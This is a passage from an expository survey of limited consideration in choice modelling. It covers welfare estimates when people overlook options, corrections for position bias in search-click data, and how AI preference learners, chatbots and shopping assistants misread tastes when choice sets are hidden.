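This is worth $1.58, because each dollar is worth 0.5 units. But in the equivalent full-consideration model, everyone already considers the good and 60% would never buy it, so awareness is worth nothing. The price rise costs $0.80 per person in both models, but an advertising campaign that raises awareness has value only in the limited-consideration model.

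Allen proves that if consideration can depend on unmeasured tastes in any way, the average gain from making everyone consider an option could be anything from zero to infinity. Knowing that 60% of people have never heard of the option would not be enough to determine the gain, because some of them might be willing to pay a very large amount for it, and their past choices could not show this. The exception is an option that almost everyone chooses at some observed price, because almost everyone must already consider it.

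A trial campaign can provide the missing evidence if it changes only awareness. Suppose the campaign reaches everyone, and the share who buy at $10 rises from 29.2% to 73.1%, while the share who would buy at $12 rises from 20% to 50%. Then 43.9% of people gain something from learning about the good, and 30% gain at least $2. Adding up the difference in sales at all prices above $10 again gives an average gain of $1.58. If the newly informed people liked the good less than the others, the calculated gain would be smaller.

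Making people aware of an option can also harm them. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) models adverts and recommendations that may displace options a person would otherwise have considered. If an advert makes someone overlook a product they would have liked more, they are worse off. Considering more options also takes effort. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2018) shows that people who weigh the benefits of attention against the effort it takes will consider only some of their options. Ignoring an option may therefore be sensible, and any estimate of the gain from awareness should subtract the effort of paying attention.

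Barseghyan and Molinari (2023), in *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare*, estimated how much 7,736 American households buying car insurance would have gained from considering every option. Each household chose from 30 pairs of deductibles, with one deductible for collisions and the other for other damage, such as theft. The average gain from considering all 30 pairs would have been about $30, or 12.7% of the average price of the cheapest pair. They could calculate a single figure because they assumed that the pairs a household considered were unrelated to its attitude to risk.

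The figure also depends on what counts as a taste. In Barseghyan and Molinari's model, about half of households give small risks more weight than their probability justifies. If this is a mistake and not a taste, full consideration is worth only $18. The same issue affects their estimates of what would happen if insurers merged the two kinds of cover into one policy with five deductibles:

| What households consider after the merger | Average gain if the extra weight is a taste | Average gain if it is a mistake |
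|---|---|---|
| Each deductible as often as they considered the matching pair | −$3 | −$19 |
| Each deductible more often | $48 | $27 |
| All five deductibles | $52 | $30 |

The −$3 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If households considered every option, merging the policies would help them more than keeping the policies separate, even though merging removes options. Households that give small risks extra weight do so less when a single policy covers both risks. Whether simplifying insurance helps people therefore depends heavily on whether it leads them to consider more of the remaining options.

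### Whether moving people helps

Suppose a member keeps a health plan that costs $300 a year more than another with the same recorded features. If the member has never looked at the cheaper plan, switching them to it may save them $300 with little downside. But if they have looked at it and would pay $400 to avoid it, perhaps because its helpline is terrible, switching them would leave them $100 worse off. The member's past choices could be the same in both cases.

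The smart-default simulation judged plans by cost, risk and quality ratings, but this meant that the researchers had to decide what should matter to members. The alternative is to estimate tastes from people who did compare the options and use those tastes to judge what would be good for everyone. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) describe two premises of standard welfare economics: that choices reveal rational preferences, and that satisfying those preferences is the right goal. When people considered only some options, researchers need a longer list of premises:

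- People's choices among the options they considered reflect what they want and not mistakes about those options.
- People also have tastes over options they did not consider, and the estimated utility weights describe those tastes.
- Those tastes are not just a result of having lacked the options.
- Satisfying people's tastes makes them better off.

Even the first premise can fail. Some mortgage borrowers seem to have misunderstood the price of the loan they chose, so their choices are a poor guide to how much they care about price.

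### Tastes for options people have never met

It is fairly safe to assume that someone would like a cheaper version of their own health plan, because they already know its features and would presumably rather pay less. It is harder to say whether a student who has never left home would like a college in a distant city. A model can predict the student's utility from the college's price, distance and test scores, but the student may never have thought about what living there would be like.

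Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a welfare standard that does not require hidden tastes. By this standard, one option is better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other, perhaps because of the order in which they appear, the standard may not rank them.

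If applied to every choice, this standard would rank a health plan that a member never examined below the one the member has always kept. Bernheim and Rangel therefore exclude choices people make when they are wrong about their options, including when they notice only a few of them. They define a mistake as a choice of this kind that the person's better-informed choices contradict. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. The visitors know that traffic comes from the right, and would not walk in front of a car if they were paying attention.

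But if someone has never compared two plans, excluding their uninformed choices leaves no evidence about which is better for them. For people whose choices are mostly unreliable, such as those with dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people whose decisions are sound. The $1.58 estimate for the shop's good is similarly based on the assumption that people who have never heard of the good have the same tastes as those who have, so its accuracy depends on how similar the two groups are.

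Researchers also disagree about whether a welfare standard should depend on a model of how people choose. Suppose the canteen's sales figures came from one customer's many visits. When both soup and curry are available, the customer sometimes buys soup and sometimes curry, so Bernheim and Rangel's standard does not rank the two dishes unless the researcher knows which choices to exclude. The model of independent attention implies that the customer prefers curry and sometimes overlooks it. Masatlioglu and colleagues warn in *Revealed Attention* that welfare judgements made without specifying how people choose can mislead. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, also argue for using a model. But a model can mislead too, for example if the customer is just not always in the mood for curry.

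*Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent* makes the more basic objection that there is no psychological basis for the idea that people have stable preferences beneath choices that vary with context. If that is right, there may be no fact about whether the student would prefer the distant college until someone describes it, and different descriptions may produce different preferences. A trial that informs students and lets them choose would still show how they choose once informed, but not necessarily a taste they already had.

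### Tastes shaped by constraints

People may also learn to dislike what they cannot have, like the fox in Aesop's fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Suppose people in a town without buses would pay at most $1 for a ride, but after a year with buses they would pay up to $3. A planner who relied on their original tastes would reject a service that cost $2 a ride, although the riders would later be glad to have it. The later tastes are not clearly a better guide, because people may like the bus just because they got used to it.

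Dalton and Ghosal (2010), in *Decisions with Endogeneous Preference Parameters*, relate models in which preferences are not fixed in advance to Bernheim and Rangel's approach. In the bus example, one could treat the periods before and after people have the bus as two conditions for choosing. At a fare of 50 cents, they would ride in both conditions, so the bus is clearly worth having. At $2, they would ride in one condition but not the other, so Bernheim and Rangel's approach does not rank the options. Adaptation therefore makes some welfare judgements uncertain, but others are still possible.

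It also makes it harder to learn from people who have already moved. Almost all the low-income Medicare members who accepted a move to another drug plan were still in the new plan two years later. They may have liked it, got used to it or never looked at the alternatives.

Other people can limit choices too. Ribeiro (2026), in *Choice and welfare under social constraints*, studies groups whose members face a constraint that the researcher only partly knows. The members' preferences are easier to recover when their choices vary. If no women in a village cycle, for example, they may all dislike cycling or all fear disapproval. If some cycle and others walk, the walkers are more likely to prefer walking, although some may face more disapproval than others.

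Even if the researcher knows that social pressure affects choices, its effect on welfare may be unclear. *Estimating Social Norm Complementarities* (2026) notes that the same social term in a model can represent either punishment for breaking a norm or a benefit from conforming to it. Suppose the share of villagers who cycle rises from 10% to 50%, and the pressure against cycling equals 2 units of utility times the share who don't cycle. If the pressure is a punishment, each existing cyclist gains 0.8 units as it eases. If it is a benefit from conforming, each remaining non-cyclist loses 0.8 units. The difference in utility between cycling and not cycling is the same in both cases, so people make the same choices.

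The stable-consideration theorem does not cover a bicycle subsidy in this village, because the subsidy changes how many other people cycle, and so changes utility. *Demand and Welfare Analysis in Discrete Choice Models with Social Interactions* (Bhattacharya, Dupas and Kanaya, 2019) shows that data good enough to predict demand in such settings are not enough to calculate the effect on welfare. With standard assumptions about utility, the data can still place bounds on that effect.

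## Correcting click data for what users saw

Search engines and online shops record what people click on, but usually not which results they looked at. People tend to look at the top of a list, so results there get more clicks than equally good results further down. This is called position bias. A ranking system that learns from raw clicks tends to keep promoting whatever an earlier system put at the top.

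### The examination model

The usual correction assumes that people click on a result if they look at it and find it relevant:

click probability = examination probability × relevance

The examination probability depends only on the result's rank. Relevance is the probability that someone who looks at the result clicks on it, and depends only on the result and the search.

Suppose everyone looks at item A, which is at rank 1, and 10% of people click on it. Only 25% look at item B, at rank 4, and 8% click on it. Then:

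relevance of A = 10% ÷ 100% = 0.10

relevance of B = 8% ÷ 25% = 0.32

A gets more clicks, but B is over three times as relevant. This conclusion depends on the examination probability. If more than 80% of people looked at B, A would be more relevant.

This is a two-stage model in which each item enters the consideration set independently, as in the alternative-specific model. Rank shifts consideration, and the exclusion restriction is that changing an item's rank does not change how much people like it.

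The second stage differs from an ordinary choice model because people can click on several results or none. In a sample of searches on the Chinese search engine Baidu, about 47% led to at least one click and 13% to two or more (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024, *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*). The examination model therefore treats each result as a separate yes-or-no decision. It ignores comparisons between results, although someone who finds a good answer at rank 1 may never look at rank 4.

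People may also click on the top result because they trust the search engine, which violates the exclusion restriction. Suppose trust adds 5 percentage points to the click rate of whatever is at rank 1. Moving an item with a relevance of 0.10 from rank 1 to rank 4 would then cut its click rate from 15% to 2.5%, which is 17% of the original rate. For an item with a relevance of 0.32, the click rate would fall from 37% to 8%, which is 22% of the original rate. Both ratios are below the true examination probability of 25%, and because they differ, no single correction would work for both items.

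### Estimating how often people look

The most reliable way to estimate examination probabilities is to move results at random. In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) spent seven days swapping the top result with one at a random rank from 1 to 21 on a live search engine for scientific articles. If an item gets a quarter as many clicks at rank 4 as at rank 1, people look at rank 4 a quarter as often. Knowing these relative probabilities is enough, because multiplying every examination probability by the same number does not change the order of the corrected results. Swapping one pair is less disruptive than shuffling the whole list, but some users still see a worse ranking.

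Researchers can instead look for items that have already appeared at different ranks, perhaps because the company was testing two ranking systems. This takes less work, but the changes in rank may not be random. If a search engine moves a news story to the top on the day it becomes important, the extra clicks are partly due to the story's greater relevance.

A third approach estimates examination and relevance together, using each result's features to predict its relevance. One version uses expectation-maximisation, the algorithm that divided the snack machines' sales around stockouts, to divide the missing clicks between people who did not look and people who looked but rejected the result. If the current estimates match the figures for item B, then of every 100 people, 8 would click on B, 17 would look and reject it, 24 would not look but would have clicked if they had, and 51 would not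 look and would not have clicked if they had.

Companies often use a "two-tower" model instead. One neural network scores a result's relevance and another scores the effect of its position. The model adds the scores and converts the sum into a click probability with a logistic curve. When ranking new results, it uses only the relevance score.

Adding the relevance and position scores resembles the soft penalty that Bierlaire and colleagues criticised. Suppose users examine rank 4 with 25% probability, and the logarithm of that probability, −1.39, is added to the relevance score. A result with a relevance score of 3 would still get clicks from 83% of users at that rank, whereas in the examination model at most 25% would click it.

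### Giving more weight to clicks from lower ranks

Joachims and colleagues used examination probabilities to reweight individual clicks, a method called inverse-propensity weighting. If a quarter of people look at rank 4, each click there counts as four. They judged a new ranking by adding up the ranks it would give to relevant results, so a lower total is better:

estimated total = sum over clicks of (item's new rank ÷ examination probability at its old rank)

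In 1,000 searches, A would get 100 clicks and B would get 80. The table compares keeping the old order with swapping the two items.

| Ranking | Total without weights | Total with weights |
|---|---|---|
| A at rank 1, B at rank 4 | 100 × 1 + 80 × 4 = 420 | 100 × 1 + 320 × 4 = 1,380 |
| B at rank 1, A at rank 4 | 80 × 1 + 100 × 4 = 480 | 320 × 1 + 100 × 4 = 720 |

The swap looks worse than the old order on raw clicks but better once the clicks are weighted. If the examination probabilities are right and none is zero, the weighted total is correct on average. The method also works when each search occurs only once, as in personal email search, because it does not need a separate click rate for each result.

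However, a few clicks can have very large weights. If only 1% of people looked at B, it would get about three clicks in 1,000 searches, each with a weight of 100. The estimate of its relevance would be right on average but have a standard error of 0.18, compared with 0.03 when 25% look. Researchers often limit the weights, which is called clipping. With a maximum weight of 10, the standard error would fall to 0.02, but the average estimate would be 0.03 instead of the true 0.32.

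In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, ignoring position bias worked better than unclipped weighting when there were few clicks. With more data, the weighted method approached the performance of a system trained on expert ratings, while the uncorrected method hardly improved. Overestimating small examination probabilities did little harm, but underestimating them could make the rankings worse.

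They also tested the method on the scientific search engine, using 21 days of clicks for training. For each search, they mixed the results of two ranking systems into one list and recorded which system's results got more clicks. The weighted system beat the uncorrected one in 95 searches, lost in 60 and tied in 102. Against the engine's existing hand-tuned system, it won 87, lost 48 and tied 83. These results come from real users' choices, but from a single small test.

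### When clicks cannot separate position from relevance

If A is always at rank 1 and B always at rank 4, their click rates cannot show which is more relevant. B's 8% click rate could mean that 25% of people look at it and its relevance is 0.32, or that everyone looks at it and its relevance is 0.08.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Matters*, found the exact condition for avoiding this problem in the examination model. It uses a network with a dot for each rank and a line between any two ranks at which the same item has appeared. With unlimited data, relevance is identified, up to a common scale, if and only if all the dots are connected, directly or through other dots. No item has to appear at every rank. For example, if one item gets half as many clicks at rank 2 as at rank 1, and another gets half as many at rank 4 as at rank 2, then people look at rank 4 a quarter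 as often as at rank 1.

Chen and colleagues report that the condition fails in TianGong-ST, a set of real search logs. A company can repair a broken network by swapping a few well-chosen items. Alternatively, researchers can assume that people look at two ranks equally often, but that assumption may be wrong.

The condition becomes harder to meet when examination depends on more than rank. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, give an example with five ranks, three types of content and two types of device, which make 30 combinations to connect. They also prove that a two-tower model does not need swaps if similar items appear at different ranks and relevance changes smoothly with their features. But adding features to describe relevance better makes similar items harder to find.

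In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) estimate a range of plausible values for each examination probability and relevance instead of a single number. On simulated clicks, the ranges for examination centred on the true values. Their widths are only a rough guide to uncertainty, because the training objective favours shrinking each range to a point. To prevent this, the researchers suggest stopping training early or rewarding wider ranges.

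### When the old system already ranked well

Earlier studies found that two-tower models performed worse when their training clicks came from a better ranking system. A good system may rarely move items, which leaves the model unidentified. But Hager and colleagues show that a problem can occur even when items move.

Suppose an old system puts recent articles at rank 1 and older ones at rank 2. Recent articles have a relevance of 0.4 and older ones 0.2. Everyone looks at rank 1 and half of people look at rank 2, so the click rates are 40% and 10%. A new model that has no data on article dates may treat the articles as equally relevant and estimate that a quarter of people look at rank 2. It will then give clicks there twice the weight they should have.

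In simulations, this kind of error grew as the old system's rankings became less random. It was just as large when the old system put the worst results first, so it comes from the link between rank and what the model omits, rather than from good ranking. The old system's quality made no difference if the model was identified and described users correctly.

Giving more weight to items at ranks where they rarely appeared removed the part of the error caused by uneven placement, but not the rest of the error from the missing information. It did not help at all when items never changed rank.

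### Tests on Baidu's search logs

Most evidence for these corrections comes from simulated clicks, which researchers often generate from the same examination model that the correction assumes. Baidu's logs provide a harder test, with over 1.2 billion searches by real users. Experts separately rated the results of about 7,000 searches. Zou and colleagues, who released the data in 2022, found that four standard corrections did no better overall than ignoring position bias.

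In their 2024 study, Hager and colleagues repeated the comparison with better-tuned models and more methods. The table shows how well the rankings matched the experts' ratings, on a scale that gives more credit for putting relevant results near the top and on which random ordering scores 6.69.

| Training method | No correction | Inverse-propensity weighting | Joint estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
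| Small model, each result separately | 7.55 | 7.44 | 7.64–7.66 |
| Small model, whole list | 7.84 | 7.89 | 7.89 |
| Small model, whole list, with a loss based on ranking quality | 8.23 | – | 8.22 |
| Language model, each result separately | 7.25 | 6.30 | 7.46 |
| Language model, whole list | 8.48 | 7.45 | 7.80 |

The choice of training method mattered much more than the correction for the small models, and corrections usually made the language models' rankings worse. But the corrections consistently improved click predictions, and four methods of estimating which results users examined all showed strong position bias.

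Hager and colleagues suggest several explanations. Real users may not follow the examination model. Baidu's results differ in height and include videos and advertisements, and *Whole Page Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) cautioned that corrections may disappoint when users do not behave as assumed. The old system was also probably strong. The researchers think a lack of identification is unlikely because their estimates of examination agreed. But they say that results probably moved for unrecorded reasons, not at random, which could have biased all the estimates in the same direction.

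The expert ratings may also be the wrong test. BM25, an older formula based mainly on matching words, scored 9.54, higher than every model trained on clicks, including those that used BM25 scores as an input. Clicks seem to predict these ratings poorly, with or without a correction. Experts may disagree with users about what is relevant, and only 13% of the searches they rated appeared in the training data for the small models. The Baidu results therefore don't contradict the live test by Joachims and colleagues, which measured what users clicked on.

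Newer findings are more favourable. In *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank*, Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva (2025) use an econometric method that predicts each search result's rank from its features, then uses those features and the difference between the actual and predicted ranks to help explain clicks. On the Baidu data, this raised a neural network's score from 0.415 to 0.553 on a scale from 0 to 1. Six other corrections also raised the score, to between 0.434 and 0.532, but on a second measure three of them did no better than no correction.

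These gains may be hard to reproduce on a search engine without expert ratings, because Islam and colleagues used such ratings to choose every model's settings in this test. The method also needs ranks to be harder to predict for some kinds of results than for others, which they checked on three other data sets. And it assumes that any link between the unrecorded influences on rank and those on clicks does not vary with the features, which is harder to check.

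### Results that the system never retrieved

A search engine first retrieves a limited number of candidates from its collection, often a few hundred, and ranks only those. Most users look at only the first few results. An item at rank 4 that gets few clicks and an item that the engine never retrieves may both seem unpopular, but users had a chance to see only the first item.

Suppose a search engine retrieves only pages that contain the exact words of a search. Users never see a page that uses a synonym instead, so its click rate and examination probability are both zero. Dividing one by the other to estimate relevance gives zero over zero, so the page's relevance could be anything from 0 to 1. Inverse-propensity weighting can't fix this because it only scales up clicks that an item received. A model can estimate the page's relevance from similar pages that people saw, but the estimate may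 be poor if the engine leaves out all pages of that kind.

Showing the page occasionally would provide evidence of its relevance. If the engine put it at rank 4 in a random 1% of searches, and a quarter of users looked at that rank, the page would be seen in 0.25% of searches. Each click would have a weight of 1/0.0025, or 400. If the page's relevance were 0.32, it would get about eight clicks in 10,000 searches, and the estimate of its relevance would have a standard error of about 0.11.

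## Learning human preferences in AI systems when options are hidden

A search engine learns nothing from people's behaviour about pages it never shows them. Other systems that use behaviour to estimate what people want have the same limitation, including robots that learn from demonstrations, chatbots trained on people's ratings and assistants that book travel.

Many of these systems use the logit formula, with each option's reward in place of its utility. They multiply every reward by the same number, which is larger for people who pick the best option more reliably. Almost any behaviour can count as a choice. For example, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats a person with an off switch as choosing between stopping a robot and letting it continue. But the formula always requires a choice set, and the designer often has to guess which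 options it contained.

### When a robot assumes the wrong options

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) imagine a robot watching someone buy peanuts. The shop sells an expensive pack with flashy packaging and a cheap, plain pack with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. If the robot assumes the shopper compared both packs, it will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

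To find out which errors do the most harm, Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across grids with lava. They tried 24 combinations of true and assumed choice sets for each class of error. The loss in the table is the reward the robot gave up by assuming the wrong set. The loss can be negative because a wrong assumption sometimes leads to a better guess.

| Class | Did the person have the best route? | Robot's assumed choice set | Average loss |
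|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves out real options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds options the person did not have | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds options the person did not have | 0.23 |
| B3 | No | Does both | 2.06 |

When the best route is in both sets, the person demonstrates it whichever set is the true one. Swapping the true and assumed sets then turns any loss into an equal gain, so gains and losses cancel out if both arrangements are equally likely. In practice they rarely are. For example, a system that assumes the person considered every available option can only add options the person didn't consider.

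The B3 errors are worse because the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. Suppose someone can cross either 8 or 12 squares of lava and chooses 8. The robot initially assigns equal probability to each square adding 0.5 to the reward or subtracting 0.5.

| Routes the robot thinks were available | Robot's belief that the person dislikes lava |
|---|---|
| 8 or 12 squares (correct) | 88% |
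| 5, 8 or 12 squares (B2) | 61% |
| 5 or 8 squares (B3) | 18% |

In the last row, the person seems to have gone out of their way to cross more lava, so the robot wrongly learns that they like lava. The robot avoids this mistake if its set of options includes the 12-square route that the person rejected.

Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a large choice set when in doubt. That protects against the most extreme error, but assuming too large a set can also cause errors, as it did in the peanut example. In another of their simulations, people thought only of routes that ended at the goal, and the loss was 0.67 even though the robot's set contained just one extra route. Freedman and colleagues also suggest that robots check the assumed options with the person, and switch to a safe default if the person chooses something outside that set.

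The simulations show how bad these errors can be, but not how common they are. The median loss was zero in every class, and much of the B3 average comes from a few very large losses, the largest of which was 24.7.

### Choosing between a chatbot's answers

Chatbot developers often ask people which of two answers is better. The usual model for these comparisons, Bradley–Terry, is the logit model with two options. The developer knows the choice set exactly, but it contains only answers the chatbot wrote.

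Suppose someone asks an AI system for comfort after a death. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the system offers two answers and both are secular, the person's choice between them can't show which kind they wanted, just as vending machine sales couldn't show how buyers respond to price if the prices never changed.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that such menus are common. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and tested 21 language models on the same everyday requests. People's preferences varied widely within each country, but the models' English answers almost all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. When a model wrote four answers separately, on average only 15% of the sets of four included one reflecting traditional values, and 30% included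 one emphasising security. Asking a single model to write four answers together that represented diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%. The percentages are approximate because an AI judge classified the answers.

Standard training methods also learned people's differing preferences better from one model's deliberately varied answers than from ordinary answers by all 21 models. Adding more models is therefore a poor substitute for carefully choosing which answers to offer people.

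People can also read both answers and miss an important difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, represents this as:

log odds of choosing A over B = default tendency + attention × (reward of A − reward of B)

If there is no default tendency, a reward difference of 4 with attention of 0.1 gives the same 60:40 split as a difference of 0.4 with attention of 1. The first difference might come from a serious but well-hidden error, and the second from a slightly clumsy sentence. Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot separate rewards, attention and defaults, however many a developer collects.

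They can sometimes reveal that something is wrong, though. If each answer has a single score, the log odds of A over B and of B over C should add up to the log odds of A over C. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 88% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C. The first two log odds add up to 2.4, but the third is only 0.4. If a developer fits the standard model anyway, with equal numbers of each comparison, B will rank first even though A beats both of the others, because the model gives B too much credit for its easily seen win over C.

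Xing applied this test to 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The votes failed the test (p = 0.008), although the inconsistencies were small. Inattention may have caused them, but so could combining votes from different people on different questions.

### Logs that omit the recommendation

An online shop's records may show that a customer searched for a watch and bought it, but not that an AI assistant had suggested it. In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) linked people's conversations with assistants to their later visits to 20 large retailers. After an assistant recommended a product or store, 89% of visits to the store showed no sign of coming through the assistant's link, and 54% followed a web search.

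Yet the recommendations seem to have influenced what people looked at. On days when people opened a product page at a store the assistant had named, 44% viewed a product from the answer they had received, while only 1.5% viewed one from a similar answer given to someone else. A shop that treated these visits as evidence of taste alone would miss that the assistant had helped form the choice set.

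Someone who already wanted the watch might also have asked about it. In an earlier study, *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026), Iannelli and Ai looked at people who had shown no recent interest in a brand. After an assistant recommended it, the share who searched for it within a week rose by 4.3 percentage points. Searches for similar brands that the assistant hadn't named rose much less. Neither study randomised the recommendations, and both authors work for Scrunch AI, a company that analyses how assistants affect shopping.

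### When the assistant makes the shortlist

If someone asks an assistant for a cordless drill, the assistant decides which drills that person will compare. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, asked six models for up to five brands in each of five product categories, with web search turned off. They repeated each request 40 times per model. Five drill brands appeared in every list, while Craftsman, a large established brand, never did.

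| Request | Lists with Craftsman drills | Lists with L.L.Bean hiking jackets |
|---|---|---|
| Names only the product | 0% | 0% |
| Describes the user's needs | 35.4% | 5.4% |
| Uses the brand's own marketing language | 81.3% | 88.5% |

The models had information about both brands but rarely mentioned them in response to ordinary requests. A preference learner that assumed users had considered Craftsman would infer that they disliked it. An assistant trained on that inference would be even less likely to mention Craftsman. Malthouse and colleagues therefore recommend listing the competing brands independently of what the models suggest.

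A shorter list isn't necessarily worse. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), AI help with search queries led shoppers to view fewer products before clicking or buying, and to click on a larger share of those they saw. The researchers attribute this to better matches. But shoppers might also view fewer products because alternatives are missing, so the drop in products viewed isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

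Even an accurate shortlist can affect what people seem to want. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, model shoppers who give too much weight to whichever of price or quality stands out. Such a shopper might choose an excellent laptop over a poor one. If an assistant instead shows them the excellent laptop beside a fairly good one, the price difference may stand out more, and they may buy the cheaper laptop even though the loss of quality outweighs the saving. Their purchase is then a misleading guide to how much they value quality, although the assistant correctly picked the two best laptops for them.

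An agent that makes the purchase itself avoids that comparison, but its own habits can then be mistaken for the user's tastes. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models the same choices between New York hotels, varying the prices and the order of the options. Five models picked the first hotel 88–100% of the time. Among the others, the average price of the chosen hotels ranged from $247 a night for GPT-5.4 to $393 for Phi-4 Mini. More capable models chose more consistently, but they differed in how much they would pay for quality. A preference learner that treated these bookings as the user's choices would infer very different preferences depending on which agent had made them.

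Other experiments found similar problems in earlier models:

- Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed agents eight products in random positions. Different models favoured different columns of the page, and telling them to ignore position made little difference.
- In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents strongly favoured the first offer they received. Some always accepted it in certain conditions, so later offers never entered the comparison.
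- Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, told agents what the user cared about. The agents then gave that one feature so much weight that they largely ignored the others.

### A traveller with no train

Suppose an AI assistant is learning the travel preferences of someone who lives far from any railway and has made ten trips, all by car or coach. For simplicity, assume the assistant starts with only two possibilities, which it considers equally likely. The person either likes trains and would take one on 50% of trips, or dislikes them and would take one on 5%.

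An assistant that assumes full consideration counts ten rejections of the train:

- probability of no train trips if the resident likes trains: 0.5¹⁰ = 0.1%
- probability of no train trips if the resident dislikes trains: 0.95¹⁰ = 59.9%

The AI system's estimated probability that the resident dislikes trains rises to 99.8%. If its fare data suggest that a train would have been cheaper each time, the system may also infer that the resident doesn't mind spending more, and start recommending expensive hotels.

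The resident then plans a holiday in a country with excellent railways. The assistant recommends a hire car and leaves trains off the shortlist, so it gets no evidence that it was wrong. Even if it did offer trains, the resident would have to choose them three times in a row before the assistant concluded that the resident probably liked them. More data from trips where trains weren't an option would only make the assistant more confident in its mistake. After 20 trips without a railway, the resident would have to choose trains six times in a row.

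A record of whether a usable train ran for each trip would correct this. With that record, the assistant would remove the train from all ten choice sets and return to its original 50%. A record of which pages the resident opened would not be enough, because people may skip the train page if they dislike trains or if they know there is no station.

The 50% also needs checking. If it comes from users who live near stations, it may be too high, because people who love trains may choose to live there. If the resident has never taken a train, they may not have a settled taste for trains yet. The assistant should include a train in the holiday shortlist or ask the resident about trains.

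### What to record

Each kind of record answers a different question about a choice.

| Record | What it helps to identify | Cost or privacy burden |
|---|---|---|
| Options shown | What the system offered, though not what the person knew from elsewhere | Cheap to store, but can reveal what the system had inferred about the person |
| Options examined | Which of the options shown got attention | Clicks are cheap to log, while eye tracking is intrusive |
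| Availability | Whether an unchosen option was out of reach | Requires past timetables or stock levels, and often the person's location |
| Price and eligibility | Response to price, and options the person could not afford or qualify for | May reveal income, health or immigration status |
| Refusals | Which options the person considered and rejected, and perhaps why | Takes the user's time, and reasons such as a disability may be sensitive |
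| Randomised menus | The effect of showing or moving an option, separate from existing tastes | Some people see worse options |
| Repeated choices | Lasting tastes, and options the person must have had | Requires a long history of one person's behaviour |

Randomised menus are much easier to use with AI agents than with people. Kireyev could give each model every hotel choice twice, with the order reversed, without affecting anyone's actual trip.

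Combining records increases the privacy burden. Iannelli and Ai used de-identified data from people who had opted in, reported only aggregate results and ruled out using the linked data to profile individuals. A personal assistant would have to link such records for one identifiable person. It can reduce the burden by storing only what it needs. In the railway example, it can store "no usable train" and delete the exact address.

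### A procedure for preference learners

1. **Record the choice set.** List the feasible options from a source other than the assistant's own suggestions. For each choice, store what the assistant showed and what was available at the time, and mark anything unknown as unknown.
2. **Test the assumed set.** Look for choices that should have been impossible and for comparisons that don't add up. Re-estimate tastes using only options the person definitely had, and see whether the results change. Passing these tests does not prove that the set is right.
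3. **Estimate tastes.** Use the recorded set where there is one. Otherwise, use a two-stage model with a shifter, such as a new railway line or a randomised menu.
4. **Report a range or abstain.** If the data fit several explanations, keep all of them. The travel assistant can recommend a coach if that would be best whether or not the resident likes trains. If the answer depends on it, the assistant should show both options or ask, and should not book anything on its own.

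Researchers have tested parts of this procedure separately, but mostly on much simpler problems. Freedman and colleagues used small simulated grids, and the experiments with shopping agents offered between two and eight products. Econometric applications usually start from a fixed list of products, but a chatbot can write a new answer every time. There may be no list of options, and no two people might compare the same pair of answers. Developers can instead estimate tastes for features such as length or tone, but they have to decide which features matter and make sure the answers vary in those features.

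Like the delivery app in the sushi example, an assistant chooses its menus using its current beliefs about the user, so it would need to randomise some of those menus.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts econometricians, who worry about identification, with reinforcement learning researchers, who can often generate more data from a simulator. Developers of assistants may have millions of recorded choices, but they cannot rerun the resident's ten trips with a railway nearby.
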